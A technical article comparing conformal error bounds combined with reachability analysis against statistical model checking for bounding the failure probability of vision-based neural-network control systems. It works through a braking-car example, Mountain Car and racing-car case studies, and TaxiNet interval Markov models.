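# Conformal Error Bounds plus Formal Verification versus Statistical Model Checking of Learned Systems

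## Two ways to bound how often a learned system fails

There are two ways to bound the probability that a system with a neural network in its control loop will break a safety requirement: conformal error bounds combined with formal verification, and statistical model checking. A typical example is a car that brakes when a network estimates from camera images that an obstacle is close. The network is the system's learned component, trained on examples, and nobody can tell from its parameters when it will be wrong.

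In the compositional approach, an analyst measures the learned component's error, computes a statistical bound on it, and then proves that the rest of the system is safe whenever the error stays within that bound. In whole-system sampling, also called statistical model checking, the analyst runs the complete system many times, counts the failures, and uses the count to compute an upper limit on the failure rate. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats sampling and formal proof as separate families of technique, while the compositional approach uses both.

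Sampling is popular for practical reasons. Corso, Moss and colleagues note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that systems are often too complex for formal verification and that real-world tests can be too dangerous during development, so engineers run the system in simulation and treat it as a black box.

### Why a camera-based controller resists direct proof

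Formal verification means proving that a system meets its requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. In principle an analyst could verify the whole car this way, camera and network included, and use no statistics at all. Taking the system apart shows why this rarely works. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, divide the loop into four parts:

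- sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- controller: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

The true state sₜ might be the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. The term eₜ covers everything else that affects the image oₜ, such as light and weather. The network computes an estimate ŝₜ of the state from the image, and the controller turns the estimate into a command uₜ. The command helps determine the next state, which in turn affects the next image. Peper and colleagues treat the controller and the dynamics as known and deterministic, and sensing and perception as black boxes.

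A direct proof needs all four parts, but the first is a problem because no equation gives the pixels of a photograph from a distance and a speed. Researchers therefore train a second network, a surrogate, to generate the images a camera would produce in a given state, and they prove safety only for a loop in which the surrogate replaces the camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera. They measure the resemblance on simulated frames.

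Researchers also disagree about how much of the variation in eₜ a surrogate should keep. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes it altogether, using a surrogate that generates exactly one image per state. Earlier surrogates took random noise as an extra input, and because the noise has no physical meaning, a verifier had to allow for a far wider range of images than the camera ever produces. On four benchmarks, including a braking car, removing the noise narrowed the computed range of the safety margin by a factor of 1.9 to 69. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a surrogate leaves out the environmental variation that makes the problem hard, and they built one whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. The objection seems right for an outdoor camera, because the same distance can give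 very different images at noon and at dusk, and a proof about only one of them is of limited use.

Scale is the other obstacle. A verifier passes a set of states through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it replaces the exact output with a larger set that is easier to describe, and the excess builds up over layers and time steps. Tighter descriptions take more computing time. On the braking benchmark of Geng, Li and colleagues, the fastest tool needed about 0.13 seconds for each box of starting states. Another tool narrowed the result by a factor of about eight but needed 98 seconds.

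The emergency-braking benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues gives an idea of how much computation verification takes in total. It has two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels, far coarser than a production car would use. Their procedure divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. For grayscale images, it took 1,043 GPU-hours to prove 6,536 cells safe and find failures in the other 3,464. For colour images, it proved safety or found a failure in just over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, but with a simpler perception network than the benchmark's own. A network of the original design and size estimated distances more than twice as accurately but was much harder to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 10 cells safe with that network, compared with 120 with the simpler one.

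*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that safety properties are harder to define in image space. For example, "the car never touches the obstacle" is a simple condition on distances but has no obvious counterpart in pixels.

The compositional approach avoids all of this by replacing sensing and perception with a single quantity. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) writes the network's output as the true value plus an error term. A proof about the controller and the dynamics then needs only a bound on that error and doesn't have to deal with images. Such a bound is a contract, a statement that a component guarantees a property whenever a stated assumption holds. Here the learned component guarantees a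 certain accuracy under certain conditions, and the proof takes that accuracy as given.

### Episodes, confidence and dependence

An episode is one complete run of the system, from a randomly drawn start to a fixed end time. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a new episode violates the safety requirement. Nobody can observe p directly. Its value depends on both the system and the conditions the episodes are drawn from. If engineers test a car only in June, for example, p is the car's failure probability under June conditions.

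Any bound on p computed from data can be wrong, since the data may by chance contain unusually few failures. The confidence level, 1 − δ, commonly set at 95%, limits how often this happens. If a laboratory repeated the data collection many times and computed a bound each time, at least a share 1 − δ of those bounds would be correct. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a procedure sound only if it reaches the promised share for every possible value of p. They found that many existing tools use unsound procedures.

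Both methods also need an assumption about how episodes relate to one another. Episodes are independent if the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of any other. They are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeability is the weaker condition because it also allows some dependent draws. Suppose a company picks 1,000 test drives at random, without replacement, from a log of 5,000. The picks are not independent, because each one changes what remains in the log, but they are exchangeable, because every order is equally likely.

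Single camera frames satisfy neither condition, because each frame resembles the one before it and the obstacle is nearer at the end of an approach than at the beginning. It therefore makes sense to count episodes rather than frames, so 1,000 episodes of 100 frames each count as 1,000 samples.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events depend on each other in unknown ways. If the network's error exceeds its limit with probability at most 0.01% in each of 100 frames, the chance that it does so at least once during the episode is at most 1%. However, Geng, Waite and colleagues point out that splitting the permitted probability over more and more time steps eventually makes the error limits too wide for practical use. One way to avoid the split is to record only the largest error in each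 episode and bound that.

### Three tools

The compositional approach uses reachability analysis to prove safety. The analysis starts from all permitted initial states and computes, step by step, a set containing every state the system could occupy next if the component's error stays within a given limit. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states before the end time, this proves the system safe up to that time for any error within the limit. The sets usually also include states the system cannot reach, so an overlap may be a false alarm. The analyst repeats the calculation with larger limits to find the error tolerance, e*, the largest limit for which the proof still succeeds.

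Conformal prediction gives the statistical bound on the error. The analyst holds back some episodes from training, called the calibration set, and ranks them by the size of the error in each. If a new episode is exchangeable with these, its error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. The analyst can therefore choose a value near the top of the ranking that the new error will exceed with probability at most α, the miscoverage level. The rank of that value depends on α and the number of calibration episodes. The analyst does not need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed. However, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the calibration set and the new episode, so after an unlucky calibration set the true chance of exceeding the bound can be higher than α. Lindemann and colleagues also cover a stricter guarantee that holds for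 the specific calibration set used, with its own confidence level.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is used when sampling the whole system. Each episode is a trial that passes or fails, and for a fixed number of independent trials with failure probability p, the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of any number of failures. The upper bound is the largest p at which a failure count this low or lower would still occur with probability at least δ. Budde and colleagues recommend this method over the textbook interval based on the normal approximation, which performs worst for very reliable systems. When the data contain no failures, the textbook interval shrinks to the single point zero, which wrongly implies that the system has been proved never to fail.

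### The braking car

A car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and a network estimates the distance from camera images. When the estimate falls to 12 m, the controller applies the brakes, which decelerate the car at 5 m/s² until it stops. These figures are realistic. UN Regulation No. 152 (reproduced in a consultation draft of the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, 2026) requires emergency braking systems to command a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s² and to work at least between 10 and 60 km/h.

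The car's stopping distance is v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 m. Suppose the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 m. When the car is 10 m from the obstacle, the estimate is then at most 12 m, so braking has begun by that point and the car stops in time, in the worst case just short of contact. The error tolerance is therefore e* = 2 m. This proof is short because the dynamics are simple. Where no such formula exists, reachability analysis can be used to find the tolerance. The calculation ignores the delay between images. At 20 frames a second, the car would travel 0.5 m between estimates, which would cut the tolerance to 1.5 m.

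An engineer runs 1,000 independent episodes. In 8 of them the estimate exceeds the true distance by more than 2 m at some moment, and 1 episode ends in a collision. If the car brakes as the model assumes, the collision must be among the 8, because the proof rules out a collision in the others.

The errors in the remaining seven were harmless, as most large errors are, because they did not change whether the car braked in time. If the estimate is 45 m when the true distance is 40 m, the controller would not brake at either distance. An overestimate after braking has begun has no effect because the brakes stay on. The car collides only if the estimate stays above 12 m until the car is less than 10 m from the obstacle, since a single reading of 12 m or less before then makes it brake in time. Underestimates cannot cause this collision, but they make the car brake early, which is a nuisance and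 can be a hazard in traffic.

Research on automated driving draws the same distinction. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as relevant to safety only when it changes the planner's judgment of how safe the situation is. The danger of an error depends heavily on its position. *The missing link* (2021) observes that failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while failing to detect a distant one may be benign, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a rule of thumb that rates errors directly ahead of the car as more likely to be critical than errors to the side. The danger also depends on the car's intended path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that the network misses completely, without consequence, because the planned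 motion would not have led to a collision with it.

The engineer can make two claims from the 1,000 episodes. For the compositional claim, the engineer sets α at 0.9% in advance and takes the largest overestimate in each episode. Conformal prediction then returns the 992nd smallest of these 1,000 values, which is within the 2 m tolerance because 992 episodes stayed within it. The claim is that a new episode will end without a collision with probability at least 99.1%, provided that the model of the car and its brakes is correct. The whole-system claim requires only the number of collisions. One collision in 1,000 episodes gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.47% on the failure probability, with 95% confidence.

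The 0.9% and 0.47% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a marginal guarantee and the second carries a confidence level. At 95% confidence, 8 large overestimates in 1,000 episodes give a bound of 1.4%, about three times the bound from the collision count. The compositional claim is weaker here because it counts seven harmless episodes as failures, but its braking proof holds for every network whose overestimates stay within 2 m.

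Choosing between the claims therefore takes more than a comparison of percentages. The choice also depends on how much data each approach needs, for instance to support a failure probability below one in 10,000. Each claim also rests on assumptions, such as brakes that deliver 5 m/s² on a wet road or future episodes that resemble the recorded ones, and it matters whether those assumptions are explicit. Finally, the choice depends on how much of the evidence the engineer has to produce again after retraining the network.

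## Conformal error bounds fed into reachability analysis

For most systems, the compositional approach needs reachability software to turn an error bound into a safety proof. Computing the bound from recorded errors takes a few lines of code. Getting a bound small enough for the proof to succeed is the hard part, and most of the research deals with that.

### From recorded episodes to an error bound

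The analyst runs the complete system n times with the controller that will be deployed, because a different controller would lead the system to different states and produce different errors. At every time step k, the analyst records the true state xₖ and the network's output yₖ. A simulator provides the true state directly, while a test track requires a second instrument, more accurate than the camera, to measure it. The output can then be written as yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ, where g(xₖ) is the part of the state the network should estimate, for instance the distance but not the speed, and vₖ is the error.

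An episode's score is its largest absolute error, R = max |vₖ| over all time steps. The braking example counted only overestimates, but a general proof has to allow for errors in both directions. Some researchers apply the same scoring to errors in the controller's actions or in the predicted trajectory.

The analyst sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the bound, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 2,000 episodes and α = 5%, the rank is 1,900.95 before rounding, so the bound is the 1,901st smallest score and 99 scores lie above it.

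When the score of a new exchangeable episode is ranked with the other n scores, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It stays within the bound if it takes one of the first ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ places, which has probability ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), or at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability.

The rule is also nearly exact. For continuous scores, Lindemann and colleagues note that the coverage, meaning the probability that a new score falls within the bound, is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 2,000 episodes, coverage therefore exceeds 1 − α by at most 0.05 percentage points, so the ranking would not explain a final safety claim much weaker than the system's actual safety justifies.

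If there are too few episodes, the required rank exceeds the number of episodes, n, and the rule gives an infinite bound. A finite bound needs n ≥ (1−α)/α, which means at least 19 episodes for α = 5% and 999 for α = 0.1%. These minimums give only a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that, with 100 episodes and α = 5%, there is a 43.6% chance of drawing a calibration set whose true coverage is below 95%.

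### Why the reachable sets contain a new episode

The reachability software replaces the unknown error with the interval [−η, η], where η is the error bound, so the controller may receive any value in g(xₖ) + [−η, η]. The software then computes the reachable sets X₁, X₂ and so on up to the end time T, beginning from the set X₀ of permitted starting states. The error may take any value in the interval at each step, regardless of its value at the previous step.

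Suppose η = 1 m and the braking car takes 20 images a second, so that it travels 0.5 m between images. From 13 m down to 11 m, the estimate can fall on either side of the 12 m threshold, so the analysis has to cover both braking and driving on. Braking can begin at any of five successive images. The car stops 3 m short of the obstacle if braking begins at 13 m, and just over 0.5 m short if it begins at the latest possible point, just over 10.5 m away. No computed set touches the obstacle, so the proof succeeds.

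Few systems allow such a short list of cases. Geng, Waite and colleagues use Verisig, a tool that describes each set by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial that approximates the state, plus an interval wide enough to cover the approximation error.

The containment theorem combines the conformal error bound with the reachability analysis. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, all errors in a new episode stay within η. Suppose also that the sets X₁ to X_T contain every state the system can reach from X₀ while its errors stay within η. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the new episode stays inside the sets at every step.

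To prove this, consider an episode that leaves the sets, and let k be the first step at which xₖ lies outside Xₖ. The episode started in X₀, so k ≥ 1 and xₖ₋₁ was in Xₖ₋₁. If the error at step k−1 had been within η, Xₖ would have contained xₖ by construction, so the error exceeded η. Every episode that leaves the sets therefore contains an error above η, and episodes with such an error have a total probability of at most α.

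If the sets also avoid all unsafe states, the failure probability is at most α. The argument needs no assumption about how errors in successive frames depend on each other, because the only random quantity it uses is the score of the whole episode. It gives only an upper bound, because an episode can exceed η and still end safely, as in the braking example.

### Bounds that change over time

A single error bound for a whole episode has to cover the largest error in that episode. If a network is accurate to 0.2 m during most of an approach but off by 1.5 m once, the proof has to allow for errors of up to 1.5 m throughout.

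The obvious remedy, a separate bound for each time step, requires many calibration episodes because the union bound leaves each of the T steps only α/T of the permitted miscoverage. For 90 steps and α = 5%, that is 0.056% per step. With 2,000 calibration episodes, the required rank at each step is 2,000, so the bound is the largest calibration error at that step. With 1,500 episodes, the required rank is 1,501, which exceeds the number of episodes, so the bound is infinite.

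The union bound also overcounts. Large errors tend to come in runs, since a patch of glare lasts for several frames, but the sum treats each frame in the run as a separate way to fail. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, measured the effect on two neural networks that forecast 2.5 seconds ahead, one for the positions of simulated pedestrians and one for the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter. With a coverage target of 95%, the union bound gave average coverage of 99.5% for the pedestrians and 99.3% for the aircraft. This excess coverage comes with wider error bounds, which make the proof harder.

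Their alternative keeps one score per episode but weights the time steps:

R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T)

Here Rₜ is the error at step t, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Conformal prediction gives a single bound C on this score. If the score is at most C, the error at each step t is at most C/wₜ, so a small weight allows a large error. For example, if errors reach 0.5 m at the first of two steps and 2 m at the second, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scale both to 0.4, and C = 0.4 gives limits of 0.5 m and 2 m. No union bound is needed, because there is only one score to rank.

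An optimiser chooses the weights that make C as small as possible. It must use different episodes from those that later determine C, because it fits the weights to the particular errors in its data. Those episodes therefore get unusually low scores and are no longer exchangeable with a new one. With weights from a separate data set, average coverage was 95.6% for the pedestrians and 95.3% for the aircraft, very close to the target, and the bounds were narrower, especially for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the larger gain to longer tails in the pedestrian errors, which widen the union bound more because it needs a far more extreme quantile than the weighted score does.

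The aircraft study split 1,000 episodes between the weights and calibration. Using 400 of them for the weights instead of 100 narrowed the bounds slightly, but it left fewer for calibration, and the standard deviation of the coverage over 100 repetitions rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

### Bounds that depend on the state

Weights over time suit a forecast, which gets worse the further ahead it reaches. A camera's accuracy depends on glare, speed and range rather than on how long an episode has run, and two episodes can reach the same difficult spot at different times. A time-based bound therefore has to be wide at every step when an episode might be there. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) ties the bound to the state instead. Geng, Waite and colleagues later extended the method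 to multidimensional regions.

The analyst divides the state space into M regions, S₁ to S_M. An episode's score for region Sᵢ is the largest error that occurs while the true state is in that region:

Rᵢ = max |vₖ| over all steps k with xₖ in Sᵢ

The conformal rule turns these scores into an error bound ηᵢ for region Sᵢ, using a miscoverage level αᵢ. A new episode violates this bound with probability at most αᵢ. By the union bound, it violates at least one of the regional bounds with probability at most α₁ + … + α_M, and the analyst chooses the levels so that this sum equals α. The containment proof is the same, except that the software now adds the interval [−ηᵢ, ηᵢ] whenever the state is in Sᵢ.

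The union bound is needed again, but it divides α among perhaps seven regions instead of 90 time steps. If all 1,500 calibration episodes enter a region and that region gets an equal seventh of α = 5%, its bound is the tenth-largest error instead of infinite, as it was with 90 time steps.

In the braking example, suppose the network can be wrong by up to 3 m when the obstacle is more than 20 m away, but only by up to 1 m at closer range. A single bound of 3 m exceeds the tolerance, so the proof fails, but it succeeds with separate bounds for the two regions. Beyond 20 m, an error of 3 m cannot bring the estimate down to 12 m, and within 20 m the error is small enough for the car to stop. With state-dependent bounds, the proof can therefore allow some of the harmless errors that made the compositional claim weak.

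Ideally the bound would hold with the chosen probability at each individual state. Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. A regional bound is a compromise that holds with the chosen probability only on average over the region, and the network may be much worse in one part of the region than elsewhere.

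The levels αᵢ need not be equal. If a region has a long tail of rare, large errors, giving it a larger share of α greatly reduces its bound by bringing it below the tail. The other regions then need higher confidence, but this raises their bounds only slightly if their errors are all of similar size. The earlier version of the method used equal shares, and the later one uses an optimiser to choose the shares and regions together.

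Geng, Waite and colleagues choose the regions by cutting the state space into boxes parallel to its axes, and search for good cuts with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of 1,000 candidate divisions. In each of 100 generations, it retains the better half and produces new candidates by recombining and randomly changing the survivors. The loss is lower when the bounds are small, and it gives more weight to regions that episodes visit often and to early time steps, since an early error has longer to spread. With the discount factor of 0.9 per step used for Mountain Car, a bound at step 20 counts about an eighth as much as one at the start.

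The search uses the loss function as a proxy because running the full reachability analysis for every candidate would take far too long. The proxy seems reasonable, since in the experiments of Waite and colleagues, adding the time discount to the search for seven regions reduced the largest reachable set by about a fifth and nearly halved the computing time. As with the time weights, the search uses one set of episodes and the bounds are computed from another.

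#### Branches and how to merge them

State-dependent bounds are difficult for the tool to handle because a reachable set can straddle the border between two regions with different error intervals. The tool then has to follow each part of the set separately, and each part may split again at another border.

Many branches overlap, and Verisig can drop those that lie entirely inside another without loosening the result. For seven regions, Waite and colleagues found that this cut the average computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds with no change in the largest reachable set. A more aggressive version, which enlarges branches so that they contain others, took 3,096 seconds but made the largest set a third wider.

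Geng, Waite and colleagues added a hard limit on the number of branches. When the count exceeds the limit, a clustering algorithm groups branches whose midpoints lie close together, and the tool replaces each group with a single set. To build that set, the tool averages the group's Taylor models and widens the error interval until the result covers every member. The guarantee still holds because the new set contains all the states of the old ones, but it also contains extra states, which make false alarms more likely.

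### Two case studies

Geng, Waite and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles, with a 95% coverage target for both, and compared it with the time-weighted bounds of Cleaveland and colleagues.

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb the hill on its right, so it must first go up the left slope to gain momentum. In this version, a neural network estimates the car's position from greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels, and a second, much smaller network sets the engine's thrust. The thrust network receives the true velocity, since velocity cannot be determined from a single image. The position network was trained on images with varying contrast, but the experimenters blurred the images in the recorded episodes, which made its errors vary sharply with position.

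They recorded 4,000 episodes of 90 steps each, and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds, and 2,000 to test them. The table gives the results for equal shares of α and for the best time-based bound. Total width is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all 90 steps. The track is 1.8 units long.

| Error bound | Total width | Largest width | Hours | Coverage in test |
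|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.07 | 0.203 | 100 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 5 regions | 5.14 | 0.163 | 131 | 94.7% |
| 6 regions | 4.93 | 0.154 | 159 | 94.7% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 | 94.2% |

Seven regions gave sets 21% narrower in total than the best time-based bound, but took more than five times as long to compute. The time-based method's total width ranged from 5.51 to 6.61 depending on how many episodes were used to set the weights, so the slight advantage of four regions may be due to chance. The advantage of seven regions looks real, particularly in the largest width, which fell by about a third. Letting the optimiser choose unequal shares of α made little difference, and almost none with seven regions.

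Geng, Waite and colleagues also point to their method's higher test coverage, 95.2% against 94.2%. This is weak evidence because, with calibration and test sets of this size, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points from chance alone.

The starting positions raise a more serious concern. The episodes began anywhere in a range 0.1 wide, but Waite and colleagues computed the set sizes from 200 slices of 0.0001 each, which, as they state, cover only the middle fifth of that range. The comparison between methods is fair, but a 95% claim about new episodes requires reachable sets from the whole range. They plotted those sets for their best bound and for the time-based one.

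The racing car is closer to a real application. It is a one-tenth-scale model that must take a corner between walls, using a laser scanner instead of a camera. A neural network uses 21 distance readings to estimate the car's distance from its ideal line and its heading error. A particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the position at once, smooths these estimates. The controller steers 15 degrees, its maximum, to the left or right depending on the sign of the combined error. Most of the perception error occurs near the corner.

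The researchers again recorded 4,000 episodes, each with 50 steps, or five seconds of driving. They used 1,000 to choose the regions, 1,000 for the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With nine regions and unequal shares of α, the analysis proved that the car keeps at least 20.95 cm from the walls as long as its errors stay within the bounds. The best division gave 21.12 cm, and the best time-based bound gave 19.99 cm.

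The extra centimetre is a small gain. The total area of the reachable sets was almost the same for the two methods, 2.46 m² with nine regions and 2.47 m² for the tightest time-based bound. But the nine-region bounds reached 97.5% coverage in the test, well above the 95% target, so roughly half of the permitted 5% miss rate went unused. Geng, Waite and colleagues suspect that the union bound over the regions is the cause. If so, a tighter way of combining the regions might narrow the sets.

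Computing time was similar for both methods, about 200 hours, because most of the branching came from the controller. Whenever the estimated error could be either positive or negative, the analysis had to follow a car steering hard left and another steering hard right. The limit on branches therefore mattered much more than in Mountain Car, where the count never reached it:

| Branch limit | Total area (m²) | Proved clearance (cm) | Hours |
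|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.89 | 8.99 | 49 |
| 50 | 3.06 | 19.92 | 74 |
| 100 | 2.61 | 20.95 | 109 |
| 200 | 2.48 | 20.95 | 165 |
| 300 | 2.46 | 20.95 | 213 |
| 500 | 2.45 | 20.95 | 336 |

Raising the branch limit above 100 took more computing time and produced smaller sets, but it did not increase the clearance. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, a little over halfway through the episode, when there are still few branches. Most branches appear later, when the car is farther from the wall. An engineer who cares only about the walls could set the limit at 100, which takes a third of the computing time of a limit of 500.

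### Where the method breaks down

Finer regions soon have too little data. When 5% is split equally among seven regions, a region's bound is infinite unless at least 139 calibration episodes enter it. Cutting in two dimensions makes this worse because it creates boxes that few or no episodes enter. The genetic algorithm discards most divisions with infinite bounds and repairs others. It ignores empty boxes during the search, but the reachable sets can still extend into them because those sets include states that no real episode reaches. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore attach each empty box to the neighbouring region with the smallest bound. The guarantee still holds if the final calibration uses the enlarged regions, even though choosing the smallest bound looks optimistic.

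The theorem would also allow the analyst to rank all 1,500 episodes for each region, giving a score of zero to any episode that never enters the region and so cannot break its bound. The bound would then be finite even in rarely visited regions, and it could be zero in a region that very few episodes enter. Such a bound would be valid for whole episodes, but it would not measure how well the network works in that region.

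Error also compounds over time. A wider set of states allows a wider range of estimates, and therefore more commands, which widen the next set. Because the conformal bound limits only the size of the errors, the analysis also has to consider sequences of errors that no real network would produce, such as the largest overestimate in one frame and the largest underestimate in the next. With a single bound for the whole Mountain Car track, the largest reachable set in Waite and colleagues' tests was 0.939 wide, which is more than half the track and barely narrows down the car's position.

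Better algorithms can remove part of this accumulation, which Akinwande and colleagues also face when they verify a loop with generated images. Where step-by-step analysis fails, they bound several steps at once, which preserves the connections between the steps. They also work backwards from the unsafe states and check whether the two analyses meet. Both techniques take more computing time per case, and neither can shrink the error bound itself.

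Branching limits the size of system the method can handle. Analyzing five seconds of driving took more than 100 hours, even though the racing car has only four state variables and its controller has only two possible commands. Capping the number of branches keeps the computation finite, but a cap of 25 reduced the proved clearance by more than half.

The most basic restriction is that the analyst must know the dynamics. The containment proof relies on sets that include every state the real system can reach, and the software computes those sets from equations. If the braking car decelerates at 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, its stopping distance grows from 10 m to 11.1 m and the error tolerance falls from 2 m to 0.9 m. Perception data would not reveal the change, however many episodes the analyst records. An analyst who knows the range of possible decelerations can prove safety for the lowest, but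 with a smaller tolerance.

When there are no trustworthy equations for a system, conformal prediction can bound the error of a model learned from data. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the next state, bounds its prediction error with the time-weighted score, and runs reachability analysis on the network plus the bound. Huang and colleagues fit a linear model to recorded trajectories and score each trajectory by its largest prediction error, scaled to the typical error at each step. Because they rank one score per trajectory, longer episodes do not raise the minimum number of calibration trajectories. In their experiments, average coverage stayed above 99% even when the starting states and the controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the recorded states lost coverage.

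However, these methods solve a different problem. Ma and colleagues assume a controller that sees the true state, and Huang and colleagues allow for measurement noise only if the analyst already knows a bound on the noise that holds with a given probability. A vehicle with both a learned camera system and unknown dynamics would need one conformal bound for perception and another for the dynamics. The two bounds would have to share α, and the reachability analysis would have to carry both errors through every step.

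## Probabilistic models of the learned component

With a worst-case error bound, one large error makes the whole episode count as a failure, even if the next image would have corrected it. The alternative is to measure how often the network makes each kind of error in each situation, and use software to calculate how often those errors lead to an accident.

### The taxiing study

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading. The researchers divided the distance into five bins and the heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions, and counted its mistakes. These are the counts for heading:

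| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability, such as the 4.3% chance that the network classifies a left-heading aircraft as heading straight. These probabilities replace both the camera and the network. Combined with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, they form a Markov chain, a model with a finite number of states in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees from the line, within a given number of steps. One calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on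 a laptop. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation, because the model contains only the network's error frequencies.

The frequencies may be wrong because they come from a finite sample. TaxiNet never read a left-heading aircraft as heading right in 2,101 images, but this does not prove that it never will. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final result with a second tool. Even though they left out every misreading that did not occur in their data, the tool could not get past four steps within two hours.

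### Intervals in place of frequencies

Peper and colleagues build the uncertainty into the model from the start. One of their test systems is a version of Mountain Car with noisy images. They divided position and velocity into 1,008 tiles and the network's error into 11 bins. For each tile, they collected 100 images with the car in that tile and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval for the frequency of each error bin.

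Suppose all nine heading intervals computed from the TaxiNet counts must be correct at the same time with 95% confidence. By the union bound, each may then be wrong with probability 5%/9, or about 0.56%. The network read 91 left-heading aircraft as straight, and the interval for the probability of that misreading is 3.2% to 5.7%. If only this interval had to be correct with 95% confidence, it would be 3.5% to 5.3%. The interval for the misreading that never occurred is 0 to 0.28%, and the interval for the correct reading is 94.3% to 96.8%.

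The next step adds the controller and the dynamics, which the analyst knows. For each combination of tile and error, an algorithm computes the command and the next state at the corners of the combined box, then lists every tile that the resulting range touches. A tile contains many positions, so the same command can lead to several tiles. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which some transitions have probabilities known only to lie within intervals and others have no assigned probabilities.

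Checking only the corners is a separate weakness. It is enough if the next state changes steadily across the box, but the controller in this test is a neural network that chooses between three thrusts, and it could choose a different one in the middle of a box than at any corner.

The model checker settles everything left open in the way that is worst for safety, working backwards from the end time. Suppose that an aircraft heading left will later fail with probability 1% after a correct reading, 10% if the network reads "straight" and 40% if it reads "right". The model checker first raises the most dangerous reading to its limit of 0.28%. The correct reading must keep at least 94.29%, which leaves 5.43% for "straight". The failure probability is then

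0.0028 × 40% + 0.0543 × 10% + 0.9429 × 1% ≈ 1.6%

With the observed frequencies, it would be 1.4%. The model checker repeats this calculation for every tile and every step until it reaches the starting state.

### The nested guarantee

The final claim contains one probability inside another:

P_data [ P_episode (safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability concerns the next episode, and β is the failure probability the model checker calculates. The outer probability concerns the data and is the confidence level that β is a true upper bound on the failure probability. The two numbers should stay separate because they call for different remedies. More data can reduce δ or tighten the intervals, but if the network causes accidents in 2% of episodes, no amount of data will bring a correct β below 2%. A marginal conformal guarantee instead combines both kinds of chance into one number.

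The outer guarantee requires every interval in the model to be correct at once. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the usual solution of dividing δ over all transitions, and *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides it over all transitions with more than one possible outcome. Peper and colleagues' algorithm divides δ only among the 11 possible errors within a tile. Each of the 1,008 tiles can then contain a wrong interval with probability up to 5%, so the stated confidence does not hold for the whole model.

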